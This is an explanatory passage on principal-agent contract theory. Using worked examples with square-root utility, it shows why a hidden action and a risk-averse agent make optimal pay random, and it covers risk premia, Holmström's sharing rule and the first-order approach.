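# Contracts with a risk-averse agent: when and why optimal pay is random

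## The principal, the agent and the signal

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties with different goals and different information. In its best-known model, a principal wants some work done and decides how to pay for it. An agent does the work, which is a burden to him, and decides how well to do it. They can be an employer and an employee, a client and a lawyer, a patient and a doctor, or a company's board and its chief executive. The principal cannot see what the agent does, so she has to base his pay on something related to it that she can see, such as a sales figure or an inspector's report. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard.

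What the principal sees depends partly on luck, so the agent's pay can depend on luck too, even when he does exactly what she wants. Like most people, a risk-averse agent prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average, so he wants extra money for carrying the risk. The risk would hardly matter to an agent who cared only about his average pay. Much of the theory is about how large the extra pay is, and whether a principal would ever make pay more random on purpose.

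*The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973) posed the problem in general terms. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999), which dates from 1975, studied how to motivate an agent whose behaviour nobody can observe. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) showed when an additional signal of the agent's effort makes a better contract possible.

### Actions, signals and payments

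*Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) uses a convenient version of the model. The agent picks one action from a list numbered 0 to n. Action a brings the principal an average income of r_a and costs the agent c_a. Action 0 is doing nothing, with r_0 = c_0 = 0. Action 1 is the one with the lowest cost among the rest or, if several tie, the one of those with the highest average income.

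The principal observes a signal. An information structure is a table with the probability of each signal under each action, so that every row adds up to 1. With two actions besides doing nothing and two signals, it looks like this:

| | High signal | Low signal |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | p | 1 − p |
| Action 2 | q | 1 − q |

If q = 1 and p = 0, the signal reveals the action. If q = p, it provides no evidence about the action. If q is larger than p and neither is 0 or 1, a high signal is evidence for action 2 but does not prove it.

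The table has no row for action 0, because an agent who does nothing receives nothing. In effect, the principal can tell whether the agent took the job, but not which kind of work he did.

In older versions of the model, the principal sees the outcome of the work. A salesman's revenue, for example, is both what the firm earns and its only evidence of how hard he tried. Babichenko and colleagues separate the income from the evidence. The income r_a matters to the principal, but pay depends only on the signal. This suits a long project whose quality is known only at the end, while some evidence about it arrives early.

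A contract is a list of payments, one for each signal; t_j is the payment after signal j. Events then run in this order:

1. The principal commits herself to a contract.
2. The agent reads it and chooses an action.
3. A signal appears, with the probabilities in that action's row.
4. The principal pays the amount that the contract attaches to the signal.

*Principal-Agent Problem with Third Party* (Lin and Zhang, 2023) adds a move before these, in which an outsider chooses the information structure. Otherwise the table is given, and both parties know it, along with the incomes, the costs and each other's preferences. The principal can therefore work out what the agent will do under any contract, and she chooses the contract accordingly. The action is hidden only in the sense that she cannot make pay depend on it.

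An example in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) shows how the principal, the agent and the signal interact. In this example, the outcome is the signal, and the agent is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about his average pay. The action names are added here for readability.

| | Outcome worth 0 | Outcome worth 1 | Outcome worth 7 | Cost to agent |
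|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate work | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Hard work | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 |

Suppose the principal pays 0, 1 and 3 for the three outcomes. The agent then earns 2 on average from moderate work and 8/3 from hard work. After costs he keeps 1 from moderate work and 2/3 from hard work, so he works moderately. The principal's income averages 4, and she keeps 2 after paying him.

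The principal does better if she pays nothing for the middle outcome and still pays 3 for the best one. Moderate work then earns the agent 3/2 on average and hard work 5/2, so he nets 1/2 either way and is indifferent between them. But the principal keeps 6 − 5/2 = 3.5 if he works hard and only 2.5 if he works moderately.

By convention, the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. This is fairly harmless, because if she raises the top payment by one cent, his expected pay rises by 5/6 of a cent for hard work but only half a cent for moderate work, so he strictly prefers hard work. The convention avoids the need to specify the extra cent in every contract. With it, the most any contract can earn the principal in this example is 3.5.

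### What each party wants

The principal is risk-neutral. If the agent takes action a, her utility is her income minus the average payment:

r_a − E[t]

where E stands for the average over signals, with the probabilities that belong to action a. The agent's utility is

E[v(t)] − c_a

where v(z) is the utility he gets from a payment of z. The function v rises with z, starts from v(0) = 0, and is concave, so each further unit of money adds less than the one before. Concavity is what makes him risk-averse.

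The running example has an agent with v(z) = √z who can do two kinds of work. Action 1 brings the principal 2 and costs the agent 1. Action 2 brings her 10 and costs him 2.

Economists call v a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences between lotteries obey certain axioms, one can assign each prize a number so that the person always prefers the lottery whose numbers have the higher probability-weighted average. These numbers hold more information than a ranking of the prizes. Both z and √z rank sums of money from small to large, but they lead to different choices between a sure 4 and a coin toss for 9 or nothing. An agent with v(z) = z takes the toss, because it averages 4.5. An agent with v(z) = √z takes the sure 4, which gives a utility of 2, while the toss gives 1.5 on average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia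 of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the scale is fixed except for a positive linear change, so one can multiply all the numbers by the same positive constant and add another constant without changing any choice between lotteries.

The cost c_a is measured in units of utility, not money, so that work and pay are on the same scale. In the running example, a cost of 2 means that a sure payment of 4 would just compensate the agent for the action, since √4 = 2.

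Subtracting the cost of the work outside the average implies that the work does not change the agent's taste for money or risk, and that a large payment does not make the work less burdensome. This assumption does not fit someone who works eighty hours a week and has no time to spend what he earns. Holmström (2016) calls it "restrictive but commonly used" in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*.

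Utility of this form is popular largely because it simplifies the mathematics. *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) showed that it makes finding the best way to get a given action a convex programming problem, in which any local optimum is also a global one. The principal chooses the utilities u_j = v(t_j) that she promises after each signal, and then works out the payments. The agent's average utility is linear in her choices, and her average payment is convex in them, because the inverse of a concave increasing function is convex. She can solve this problem once for each action and then pick the action that leaves her the most after paying the agent.

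### What a contract has to satisfy

If the principal wants action a, the contract has to make it the agent's best choice. This is the incentive constraint:

E[v(t)] under a, minus c_a ≥ E[v(t)] under b, minus c_b, for every other action b

In plain words, the agent must not gain by switching to some other action. For action 2 against action 1 in the running example, with payments t_H after the high signal and t_L after the low one, the constraint reads

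q√t_H + (1 − q)√t_L − 2 ≥ p√t_H + (1 − p)√t_L − 1

The payments are the same on both sides, and only their probabilities and the cost of the work differ. The principal can therefore influence the agent only through the signal.

Individual rationality requires that neither party do worse than with no contract, which is worth 0 to both:

E[v(t)] − c_a ≥ 0 for the agent, and r_a − E[t] ≥ 0 for the principal

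The agent's participation constraint is the incentive constraint with doing nothing as the alternative. In Holmström's lecture, the contract must be worth at least as much to the agent as his outside offer. Here, that offer is worth zero.

Limited liability says that no payment may be negative:

t_j ≥ 0 for every signal j

The principal can withhold pay, but she cannot fine the agent. Dütting and colleagues justify this rule on the grounds that it reflects the unequal roles of the two parties and excludes trivial but unrealistic solutions. Holmström describes an arrangement of the kind it can exclude. If the agent is risk-neutral, the principal can rent him the whole business for a fixed sum and let him keep whatever it earns. He then has every reason to work well, which solves the incentive problem. But if the business earns less than the rent, he has to pay the difference himself, which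 many agents could not afford to do.

### When the principal can see the action

Suppose now that the principal can observe the action and write it into the contract. She offers a sum w for action a and nothing for any other. The agent accepts if v(w) is at least c_a, so the lowest offer that works is

w = v⁻¹(c_a)

where v⁻¹ is the inverse of v: it turns an amount of utility back into the sum of money that yields it. For v(z) = √z, this means squaring the cost.

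A random payment cannot persuade the agent to take action a at a lower average cost. Because v is concave, the average utility of a random payment is never more than the utility of its average, or E[v(t)] ≤ v(E[t]). If the payment gives the agent an average utility of at least c_a, then v(E[t]) ≥ c_a, so E[t] ≥ v⁻¹(c_a). In the running example, a coin toss between 0 and 16 would also persuade the agent to take action 2, since it gives him an average utility of (0 + 4)/2 = 2. But it would cost the principal 8 on average instead of 4. The difference is a risk premium, which she pays only to compensate him for the gamble.

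With a visible action, then, the agent gets a flat payment and bears no risk. Holmström's 1979 paper calls a contract that penalises every action but the right one a forcing contract, and the result the first-best solution. Ross had already remarked that the theory loses much of its interest if the fee can depend directly on the act, because the principal can then simply force the act she wants. For the running example the numbers are:

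| | Income r | Cost c | Flat payment c² | Left for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The principal asks for action 2 and keeps 6. The agent ends up with 0, the same as if he had refused, because she makes the only offer and has no reason to make it more generous. The cost of action 2 is twice that of action 1, but the payment is four times as large. Neither payment carries any risk, so this difference comes only from the curvature of v.

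When the principal can no longer see the action, a flat payment of 1 after every signal still gets her action 1, because the agent has no easier work to switch to and idling earns him nothing. Babichenko and colleagues point out that she can therefore always secure r_1 − v⁻¹(c_1), which is 1 in this example, however poor the signal. A flat payment of 4 does not get her action 2. The agent takes the 4 but does action 1, which gives him 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, while the principal earns 2 and pays 4. To get action 2, she has to pay more after one signal than after the other.

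## Expected pay and what it is worth to the agent

When pay varies with the signal, its average does not determine what it is worth to a risk-averse agent. Two contracts can cost the principal the same on average, even though one leaves the agent much better off than the other.

### Why a gamble is worth less than its average

The inequality E[v(t)] ≤ v(E[t]) is known as Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, who proved it in 1906. For a payment with two possible values, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent gets H with probability q and a smaller sum L with probability 1 − q. The average payment is

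m = qH + (1 − q)L

It lies q(H − L) above L and (1 − q)(H − L) below H. Since v is concave, it rises at least as steeply between L and m as between m and H:

[v(m) − v(L)] / [q(H − L)] ≥ [v(H) − v(m)] / [(1 − q)(H − L)]

Multiplying both sides by q(1 − q)(H − L) gives

(1 − q)[v(m) − v(L)] ≥ q[v(H) − v(m)]

and collecting the terms in v(m) gives

v(m) ≥ qv(H) + (1 − q)v(L)

The left side is the utility of the average payment, and the right side is the average utility of the payment. They are equal only if the payment is certain or v is a straight line between L and H.

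The same argument covers contracts with more than two possible payments. Replacing any two of them with their probability-weighted average cannot lower the agent's average utility, and repeating this step eventually leaves a single sure payment equal to the mean.

Conversely, a person who never prefers a gamble to getting its average payoff for certain must have a concave utility function, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* explains.

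### The certainty equivalent and the risk premium

The certainty equivalent of a random payment is the sure payment that the agent values as much:

CE = v⁻¹(E[v(t)])

The risk premium is the difference between the average payment and its certainty equivalent:

π = E[t] − CE

HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* describes the risk premium as the most income a person would give up to avoid a risk. In the running example, the coin toss between 16 and 0 averages 8 but has a certainty equivalent of only 4, so its risk premium is also 4. The agent would swap the toss for any sure payment above 4, even if that meant giving up almost half of his average pay.

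When v(z) = √z, the certainty equivalent is (E[√t])², so the risk premium is E[t] − (E[√t])², which is the variance of √t. In the coin toss, √t is either 4 or 0. Both values are 2 away from the average, so the risk premium is 4.

Most utility functions have no such formula, and economists use an approximation that Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt found independently in the 1960s. Pratt's version is in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1992), a reprint of his 1964 article. Write the payment as its mean m plus a random part with mean 0 and variance σ². For small deviations from m, the agent's average utility is about v(m) + ½σ²v″(m), because the first-order term averages out. The utility of the certainty equivalent is about v(m) − πv′(m). Setting the two equal gives

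π ≈ ½A(m)σ², where A(m) = −v″(m)/v′(m)

A(m) is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. The second derivative v″ measures how sharply the utility function bends, and dividing by v′ turns the loss of utility into a loss of money. For v(z) = √z, A(m) = 1/(2m), so the approximate risk premium is σ²/(4m). The table compares it with the exact premium for three coin tosses that all average 8:

| Payment at even odds | Certainty equivalent | Exact risk premium | Approximation |
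|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 7 | 7.97 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 12 or 4 | 7.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 16 or 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A small gamble carries a very small risk premium. Increasing the spread from 1 to 4 on either side of the mean makes the premium about seventeen times as large. Wolitzky uses the same fact in *Attitudes toward Risk* to explain why a risk-averse person does not insure fully if the insurer makes a profit. Utility is nearly linear over small risks, so the last bit of cover is not worth its price.

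The premium also depends on how much the agent earns. If v(z) = √z, the premium for a gamble of plus or minus 4 is 0.54 around a mean of 8, but only 0.20 around a mean of 20. An agent with this utility function has decreasing absolute risk aversion, meaning that the same gamble in money bothers him less when he is better paid.

### When the approximation fails

The approximation can be inaccurate even when the variance is small. Pratt assumed that the third absolute central moment, the average cubed distance from the mean, becomes small relative to the variance. This rules out gambles that become less risky only because a large loss becomes rarer. Ewald (2026) constructs such a gamble in a new paper titled *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*. The person loses a fixed amount with a probability that shrinks towards zero, and otherwise gains a small amount that keeps the mean constant.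 The variance goes to zero, but the relative error of the approximation generally does not.

A contract can easily pay a fixed amount except after a rare bad signal, when it pays nothing. Suppose an agent with v(z) = √z earns 100 with probability 0.99 and nothing with probability 0.01. The average payment is 99 and the certainty equivalent is (0.99 × 10)² = 98.01, so the risk premium is 0.99. The approximation gives 0.25. As the bad signal becomes rarer, the ratio of the true premium to the approximation tends to four, so the relative error does not vanish.

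The approximation does work if the gamble shrinks while its probabilities stay the same. Ewald credits this justification to Gollier, who multiplied a fixed risk by a factor k and let k go to zero. The formula is also exact for risks of any size when utility is exponential, −e^(−αz), and the payment is normally distributed. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the certainty equivalent in this case as the mean minus ½ασ². But a normally distributed payment can be negative, which limited liability forbids.

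### What each party gets from the same expected transfer

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The principal's expected income r_a depends on the action and not on how she pays for it. The expected transfer s = E[t] is the average amount she pays. The agent's expected utility from the transfer, E[v(t)], depends on the whole distribution of payments. If the agent takes action 2 in the running example and the toss pays him either 16 or 0, the three quantities are 10, 8 and 2. Applying v to the expected transfer would give √8, or about 2.83, which overstates what the payment is worth to him.

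The distinction between the last two disappears when the agent is risk-neutral, with v(z) = z. The principal's utility is then x = r_a − s and the agent's is y = s − c_a, so

x + y = r_a − c_a

The contract only divides this total. If action 2 brings in 10 and costs the agent 2, the two utilities add up to 8 whether the agent gets a sure 4, a sure 8 or a random payment. An expected transfer of 4 leaves the principal 6 and the agent 2, and raising it by 1 moves 1 from the principal to the agent. The action and the expected transfer therefore determine both utilities.

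With a strictly concave v, the expected transfer still determines the principal's utility but only limits the agent's. Here are four ways to pay an average of 8 for action 2 when v(z) = √z:

| Payment under action 2 | Principal's utility x | Agent's utility y |
|---|---|---|
| 8 for certain | 2 | 0.83 |
| 12 or 4 at even odds | 2 | 0.73 |
| 16 or 0 at even odds | 2 | 0 |
| 32 with probability 1/4, otherwise 0 | 2 | −0.59 |

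The principal does not care which of these she pays, as long as the agent takes action 2, but the agent would refuse the last one. By Jensen's inequality, his utility from a transfer with expected value s is at most v(s) − c_a. If v is strictly concave, he gets this much only when his pay is certain.

The agent's average pay can stay the same while his average utility falls almost to −c_a. Suppose he gets a prize of H with probability s/H and nothing otherwise. His average pay is s, and his average utility from it is s × v(H)/H. Babichenko and colleagues assume that v(z)/z goes to zero as z grows, so a large enough prize makes this utility as close to zero as one likes. As H rises from s, his utility after subtracting the cost c_a falls continuously from v(s) − c_a towards −c_a, taking every value in between.

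Risk aversion alone does not guarantee this. An agent with v(z) = z + √z is also risk-averse, but v(z)/z never falls below 1, so an average payment of s is worth at least s to him in utility, however risky the gamble.

### From a line to a region

These limits give the set of utility profiles that an action can produce. If action a brings in r_a and the principal's utility is x, the expected transfer must be s = r_a − x. Limited liability means that s cannot be negative, so x ≤ r_a. The agent's utility is at most v(s) − c_a, which is v(r_a − x) − c_a. Babichenko and colleagues therefore define

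F_a = {(x, y): x ≤ r_a, y ≤ v(r_a − x) − c_a}

The frontier of the action is the upper edge of this set, where y = v(r_a − x) − c_a. These are the profiles in which the agent takes action a for a sure payment.

The set can be drawn with the principal's utility on the horizontal axis and the agent's on the vertical axis. For a risk-neutral agent, each action gives a straight line that starts at (r_a, −c_a), where he is paid nothing, and rises to the left at 45 degrees as she pays him more. For a risk-averse agent, the frontier starts at the same point but flattens as it rises, because each further unit of pay adds less to his utility. Random pay puts the profile below this curve. Lin and Zhang draw the two cases side by side, the first as a set of parallel lines and the second as a shaded region under a curve.

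In the running example, the frontier of action 2 starts at (10, −2). It crosses the horizontal axis at (6, 0), where the agent gets a sure 4 and the principal keeps the rest. If she gives him the whole income of 10 as a sure payment, the profile is (0, 1.16).

The picture also shows the cost of risk. The toss between 16 and 0 gives the profile (2, 0), which is 4 units to the left of the frontier at (6, 0). This horizontal distance is always the risk premium, the amount the principal could save by replacing the random payment with its certainty equivalent. The vertical distance, 0.83 here, is the utility the agent would gain if she paid him the average for certain instead. Both distances are calculated as if he would still take action 2, which he would not do for a flat payment if she could not see his action.

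When the profiles possible under each action fill a region instead of a line, a profile may also no longer identify the action. With a risk-neutral agent, the utilities sum to 8 for action 2 and 1 for action 1, so the action can be worked out from the profile. With v(z) = √z, the profile (1, 0) can come from action 1 with a sure payment of 1, or from action 2 with a random payment that averages 9 but is worth only a sure 4 to the agent. Before pay, the principal earns five times as much in the second case, but all of the extra 8 goes to the agent's pay. The agent is no better off, because his certainty equivalent rises by only 3, which just makes up for the harder work.

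F_a contains every profile that action a could give, but also some that cannot arise. It has no lower limit on y, and no payment can push the agent's utility below −c_a. A particular information structure can rule out many more profiles. If q = 1, for example, the high signal always follows action 2. A contract that sets one payment for each signal then gives the agent certain pay for that action, so only profiles on the frontier are possible.

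Other points are not implementable because the principal would not choose them. The profile (0.5, 0) belongs to F_2, but she would never choose a contract that gives her 0.5 when she can get 1 by inducing action 1 with a flat payment of 1. Whether a point in F_a is implementable therefore depends on her alternatives as well as on what the action can produce.

### Money and utility are different units

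In a profile (x, y), x is an amount of money and y is an amount of utility. Multiplying v and all the costs by 10 changes none of the agent's choices, but it makes every y ten times as large, so it can change which profile has the larger sum x + y. For action 2, a sure payment of 4 gives the profile (6, 0), with sum 6, and a sure payment of 9 gives (1, 1), with sum 2. After the change of scale, the first profile is still (6, 0), but the second is (1, 10), with sum 11. Lin and Zhang include x + y among their possible measures of social welfare, but for a risk-averse agent, its ranking of profiles depends on the scale chosen for utility.

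The risk premium does not have this problem, because it is an amount of money. Rescaling v stretches the picture vertically but leaves horizontal distances alone. Adding the principal's utility to the certainty equivalent of the agent's pay, before subtracting the cost of his work, gives

x + CE = r_a − π

With a sure payment, what the principal keeps and what the pay is worth to the agent add up to the whole income from the action. With the toss between 16 and 0, the principal keeps an average of 2 out of an income of 10, and the agent's pay is worth 4 to him. The remaining 4 is part of the agent's average pay of 8, but the risk cancels its value to him.

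## Why a hidden action makes pay risky

A contract that pays the agent 16 or 0 on a coin toss can be the cheapest way to get the work done, but only when the principal cannot see his action.

### The gap between the two payments

Suppose the principal wants action a, and the agent's best alternative is action 1. With two signals, the incentive constraint is

q v(t_H) + (1 − q) v(t_L) − c_a ≥ p v(t_H) + (1 − p) v(t_L) − c_1

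Collecting terms and dividing by q − p, which is positive, gives

v(t_H) − v(t_L) ≥ (c_a − c_1)/(q − p)

The harder work raises the agent's chance of the better payment by q − p. His average gain in utility is q − p times the utility gap between the two payments, and this gain must cover the extra disutility of the work. The gap must therefore be large if the work is much harder or barely affects the signal. If q is less than 1, the agent sometimes gets the worse payment even though he does what the principal wants.

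With more actions, the contract has to satisfy such a constraint for each alternative. Babichenko and colleagues simplify this by giving every action that costs less than the one the principal wants the same signal probabilities as action 1. Of these actions, only action 1 could then tempt the agent, because it costs the least.

In the running example, let q = 1/2 and p = 1/4. Action 2 costs the agent one unit more than action 1, so the gap must be at least 1/(1/4) = 4. He also needs an average utility of at least 2 from his pay, or he would rather do nothing. Write m for this average and d for the gap. The two utilities are m + d/2 and m − d/2, and the payments are their squares, so the expected payment is

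E[t] = ½(m + d/2)² + ½(m − d/2)² = m² + d²/4

With m = 2 and d = 4, the expected payment is 4 + 4 = 8, and half of it is the risk premium. The utilities are 4 and 0, so the principal pays 16 after the high signal and nothing after the low one. She keeps 2 instead of the 6 she would keep if she could see the action. This is still more than the 1 she gets from action 1, so she accepts the cost. The agent ends up with 0 in either case.

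### A risk-neutral agent also gets random pay

The derivation of the gap does not use the agent's dislike of risk. If v(z) = z and everything else stays the same, the gap is 4 in money and the average payment must be at least 2. The principal pays 4 after the high signal and nothing after the low one. This costs her 2 on average, the same as she would pay for a visible action, so the agent's random pay carries no risk premium.

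The hidden action makes pay random, and concave utility can make that randomness so expensive that the principal gives up on the harder work. Suppose p rises to 3/8, so that the signal is less informative. The gap must now be 8. The risk-averse agent would then get 64 or nothing, an average of 32 for work that brings in 10, so the principal settles for action 1 and pays a flat 1. A risk-neutral agent would get 8 or nothing, at an average cost of 4, and the principal would still want action 2.

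| Signal, with q = 1/2 | Agent with v(z) = √z | Agent with v(z) = z |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1/4 | 16 or 0; principal keeps 2 | 4 or 0; principal keeps 8 |
| p = 3/8 | 1 for certain; principal keeps 1 | 8 or 0; principal keeps 6 |

When p = 3/8, only the risk-neutral agent's pay is random. The risk-averse agent faces a large gamble when p is below about 0.264 and none when p is above it.

### Choosing utilities instead of payments

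With more actions and signals, the principal can use Grossman and Hart's method, which Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) sets out in detail. Let f_j(a) be the probability of signal j under action a, let u_j be the agent's utility from the pay that follows signal j, and let h be the inverse of v, so that h(u_j) is the pay itself. For each action a, the principal finds the utilities that minimize the expected payment Σ f_j(a)h(u_j) while still getting the agent to take a. This minimum is C(a), which is infinite if no contract can get the agent to take a. The principal then picks the action with the largest r_a − C(a).

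C(a) is infinite if, for example, another action is easier for the agent and produces every signal with the same probability as a. In the running example with p = 1/4, C(1) = 1 and C(2) = 8. The principal chooses action 2 because it yields 10 − 8 = 2, while action 1 yields 2 − 1 = 1.

The cheapest contract for action a satisfies the following condition after every signal for which limited liability does not bind:

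h′(u_j) = λ + Σ μ_b[1 − f_j(b)/f_j(a)]

The sum runs over the alternatives b. The left side is the marginal cost of giving the agent utility after signal j, which equals 1/v′(t_j) and rises with his pay. The Lagrange multipliers λ and μ_b measure how much the participation constraint and each incentive constraint add to the principal's costs. If every μ_b were zero, the right side would be the same for all signals and pay would be flat. Stole notes that at least one μ_b is positive unless the principal wants the cheapest action.

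For the 16-or-0 contract, λ = 4 and μ_1 = 8. The low signal is 1.5 times as likely under action 1 as under action 2, so the right side is 4 + 8(1 − 1.5) = 0. The high signal is half as likely under action 1 as under action 2, so the right side is 4 + 8(1 − 1/2) = 8. These values match h′(u) = 2u at utilities of 0 and 4.

### Pay follows the evidence, not the output

A statistician would use the ratio f_j(b)/f_j(a) to judge which action produced the signal. The principal pays more after signals that are relatively more likely under the action she wants. Holmström finds this surprising because the principal already knows which action the agent took, having designed the contract to make him choose it.

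One consequence is that better results do not always earn more. Stole gives an example with three levels of output:

| | Low output | Middle output | High output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less work | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| More work | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Middle output is four times as likely after less work as after more, so it is much stronger evidence of shirking than low output. If the agent has v(z) = √z and the two levels of work lower his utility by 1 and 2, as in the running example, the cheapest contract for more work pays about 2.0 for low output, nothing for middle output and 8.2 for high output. Pay rises steadily with output only if higher output is always stronger evidence of more work, which economists call the monotone likelihood ratio property.

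### Holmström's sharing rule

If the agent can choose any level of effort a, the comparison with a single alternative becomes a derivative. Let f(x, a) be the probability density of outcome x, and let s(x) be the agent's pay after it. For a risk-neutral principal, the rule in Holmström's 1979 paper becomes

1/v′(s(x)) = λ + μ f_a(x, a)/f(x, a)

Here f_a is the rate at which the density at x changes as effort increases. The ratio f_a/f is the proportional change, which is positive for outcomes that more effort makes more likely. As before, λ is the multiplier on the participation constraint and 1/v′ is the cost of an extra unit of utility. μ is the multiplier on the condition that a small change in effort does not benefit the agent.

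Holmström describes |f_a|/f as a ratio of benefit to cost. Raising or lowering pay after some outcome has a stronger effect on effort if |f_a| is large, but the extra risk costs more if the outcome is common. The best contract therefore departs most from flat pay after rare outcomes whose probability depends heavily on effort.

He proved that μ is positive, so pay cannot be flat. Probabilities add up to 1, so more effort cannot make every outcome more likely. If f_a/f were the same for all outcomes, it would have to be zero, and effort would have no effect. So f_a/f varies with the outcome, and pay varies with it.

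### The repairman

Holmström illustrates the rule with a repairman who looks after a machine. The time x until the machine breaks down has an exponential distribution, and its mean equals the repairman's effort a. The owner earns 1 per unit of time while the machine runs. The repairman's utility from pay s is 2√s, and his effort lowers his utility by a².

For this distribution, f_a/f = (x − a)/a², so a machine that lasts longer than average is evidence of effort. Since 1/v′(s) = √s, the rule becomes

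√s(x) = λ + μ(x − a)/a²

Holmström sets λ = 1/2, which leads to a = 1/2 and μ = a³ = 1/8. The contract is then

s(x) = (x/2 + 1/4)²

The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine fails immediately, 1/4 if it lasts the average time of 1/2, and 25/16 if it lasts four times as long. If it runs for more than about 2.9, which is rare, he gets more than the machine has earned.

The mean of √s is 1/2 and its variance is 1/16, so the agent's expected pay is 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. The certainty equivalent of this pay is 1/4, so the risk premium is 1/16, a fifth of his expected pay.

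The risk premium is less than half of the owner's loss from the hidden action. Under this contract, the repairman's utility is 3/4 after subtracting the disutility of his effort, and the owner keeps 1/2 − 5/16, or about 0.19. If she could see his effort and had to leave him equally well off, she would ask for effort of about 0.76, pay him a flat 0.44 and keep 0.32. If she asked for only 1/2, she would pay a flat 1/4 and keep 0.25. So 0.06 of her loss is the risk premium, and the remaining 0.07 comes from asking for less effort, because more effort would require riskier pay.

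### When the first-order approach is valid

Holmström's rule relies on a shortcut called the first-order approach. The incentive constraint requires that no other effort be better for the agent, but the shortcut requires only that his utility be flat at the intended effort, so that a small change does not help him. His utility may still have a higher peak elsewhere, for example at zero effort. Under the resulting contract, he would then not choose the effort the principal expects.

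This problem doesn't arise with the repairman's contract, because his expected utility from effort a is a + 1/2 − a², which has a single peak at a = 1/2. Holmström had to leave open whether the approach is valid in general. Mirrlees had already shown that it can fail, and Grossman and Hart developed their procedure partly to avoid it.

The best-known sufficient conditions come from Mirrlees and William Rogerson. They require the monotone likelihood ratio property and that extra effort reduce the chance of falling short of any given output at a diminishing rate. Stole describes these conditions as very strong. If output is effort plus noise, for example, larger values of the noise must be more likely than smaller ones, which rules out normally distributed noise. Ian Jewitt found less restrictive conditions in 1988, but his proof does not work when limited liability binds.

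*Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) proves that, for a given intended effort, the first-order approach is valid if the agent's outside offer is good enough. The theorem assumes that the agent is risk-averse enough and that the density is convex in effort over a large enough range of bad outcomes. In one example, output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the agent has logarithmic utility and $50,000 of his own. The approach fails if his outside offer is worth −$1,000, but works for every positive value the paper illustrates.

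An agent with poor alternatives gets a harsh contract, which pays nothing unless output is close to the intended level. He may then do better by giving up completely. If he has a better outside offer, the principal has to pay him more in general, and he gets zero pay only after very bad outcomes, which he rarely faces.

Azevedo and Wolff also tested 25 combinations of utility functions, distributions and parameters. Except in the combinations with a fat-tailed Student-t distribution, the approach failed only when the outside offer was poor. The theorem does not specify in advance how good the offer must be, so these numerical results matter in practice. In a model with a short list of actions, like the running example, the approach is not needed because one can check each incentive constraint directly.

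### Visible or costless effort

Even when the principal sees the agent's action, pay can vary with the amount of work. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) studies a long project whose progress depends on both effort and luck. If effort is visible, the agent's wage at each moment exactly covers the cost of his effort. He works harder as the project nears completion, so luck affects his wage by changing progress. But he bears no risk, because his wage minus the cost of his effort stays constant.

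A hidden action also need not make pay risky if the wanted action is no more burdensome to the agent than the alternatives. When c_a = c_1, the required gap is zero. Holmström mentions an agent who does not mind working up to a certain level but cannot go beyond it. Such an agent would work at that level for a flat wage.

Between these extremes, the risk premium grows faster than the cost difference. As long as limited liability does not bind, the premium for an agent with v(z) = √z is

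π = q(1 − q)[(c_a − c_1)/(q − p)]²

In the running example, if action 1 cost 1.5 instead of 1, the gap would fall from 4 to 2. The principal would pay 9 or 1, and the premium would be 1 instead of 4.

### Good work that never looks bad

The agent's pay is also certain if q = 1. If p = 1/2, the principal pays 4 after the high signal and nothing after the low one. An agent who takes action 2 always gets 4. One who takes action 1 gets 4 only half the time, for an average utility of 1, which just covers his cost. The threat of getting nothing keeps him at work, but the principal never carries it out.

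It is less useful to have a signal that proves good work when it appears. If q = 1/2 and p = 0, only action 2 can produce the high signal, but half the time it does not. The table compares signals with the same q − p, and therefore the same gap of 2:

| q | p | Payments | Expected pay | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 or 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 6.25 or 0.25 | 4.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 9 or 1 | 5 | 1 |

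To remove the risk, the principal needs a signal that proves shirking, even if shirkers often escape it.

In an example from Holmström's lecture, effort is continuous and output is effort plus noise, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An agent who makes the intended effort never produces less than that level, so the principal can pay him a flat wage and punish him only if output falls below that level. If he reduces his effort by 0.1, there is a 10% chance that this will happen.

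Certain pay can still be expensive. If q = 1 and p = 0.6, the gap must be 2.5, so the principal has to pay 6.25 for certain instead of 4. Since she cannot fine the agent after the low signal, she has to offer him more after the high one. The extra 2.25 makes him better off, so economists call it a rent rather than a risk premium.

### Punishment without limit

Even if an agent who works hard can still produce low output, the cost of risk almost disappears when the principal can punish the agent as severely as she likes. Stole presents this result, due to Mirrlees, for normally distributed output. The principal pays a fixed wage unless output falls below a very low cutoff, in which case she imposes a drastic penalty.

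Suppose output averages 0 under action 1 and 1 under action 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The penalty has to deter the agent from choosing action 1 to save one unit of effort cost.

| Cutoff | Chance of penalty under action 2 | Penalty, in utility | Average utility lost under action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.3% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| −2 | 0.13% | 47 | 0.063 |
| −3 | 0.003% | 760 | 0.024 |
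| −4 | 0.00003% | 32,000 | 0.009 |
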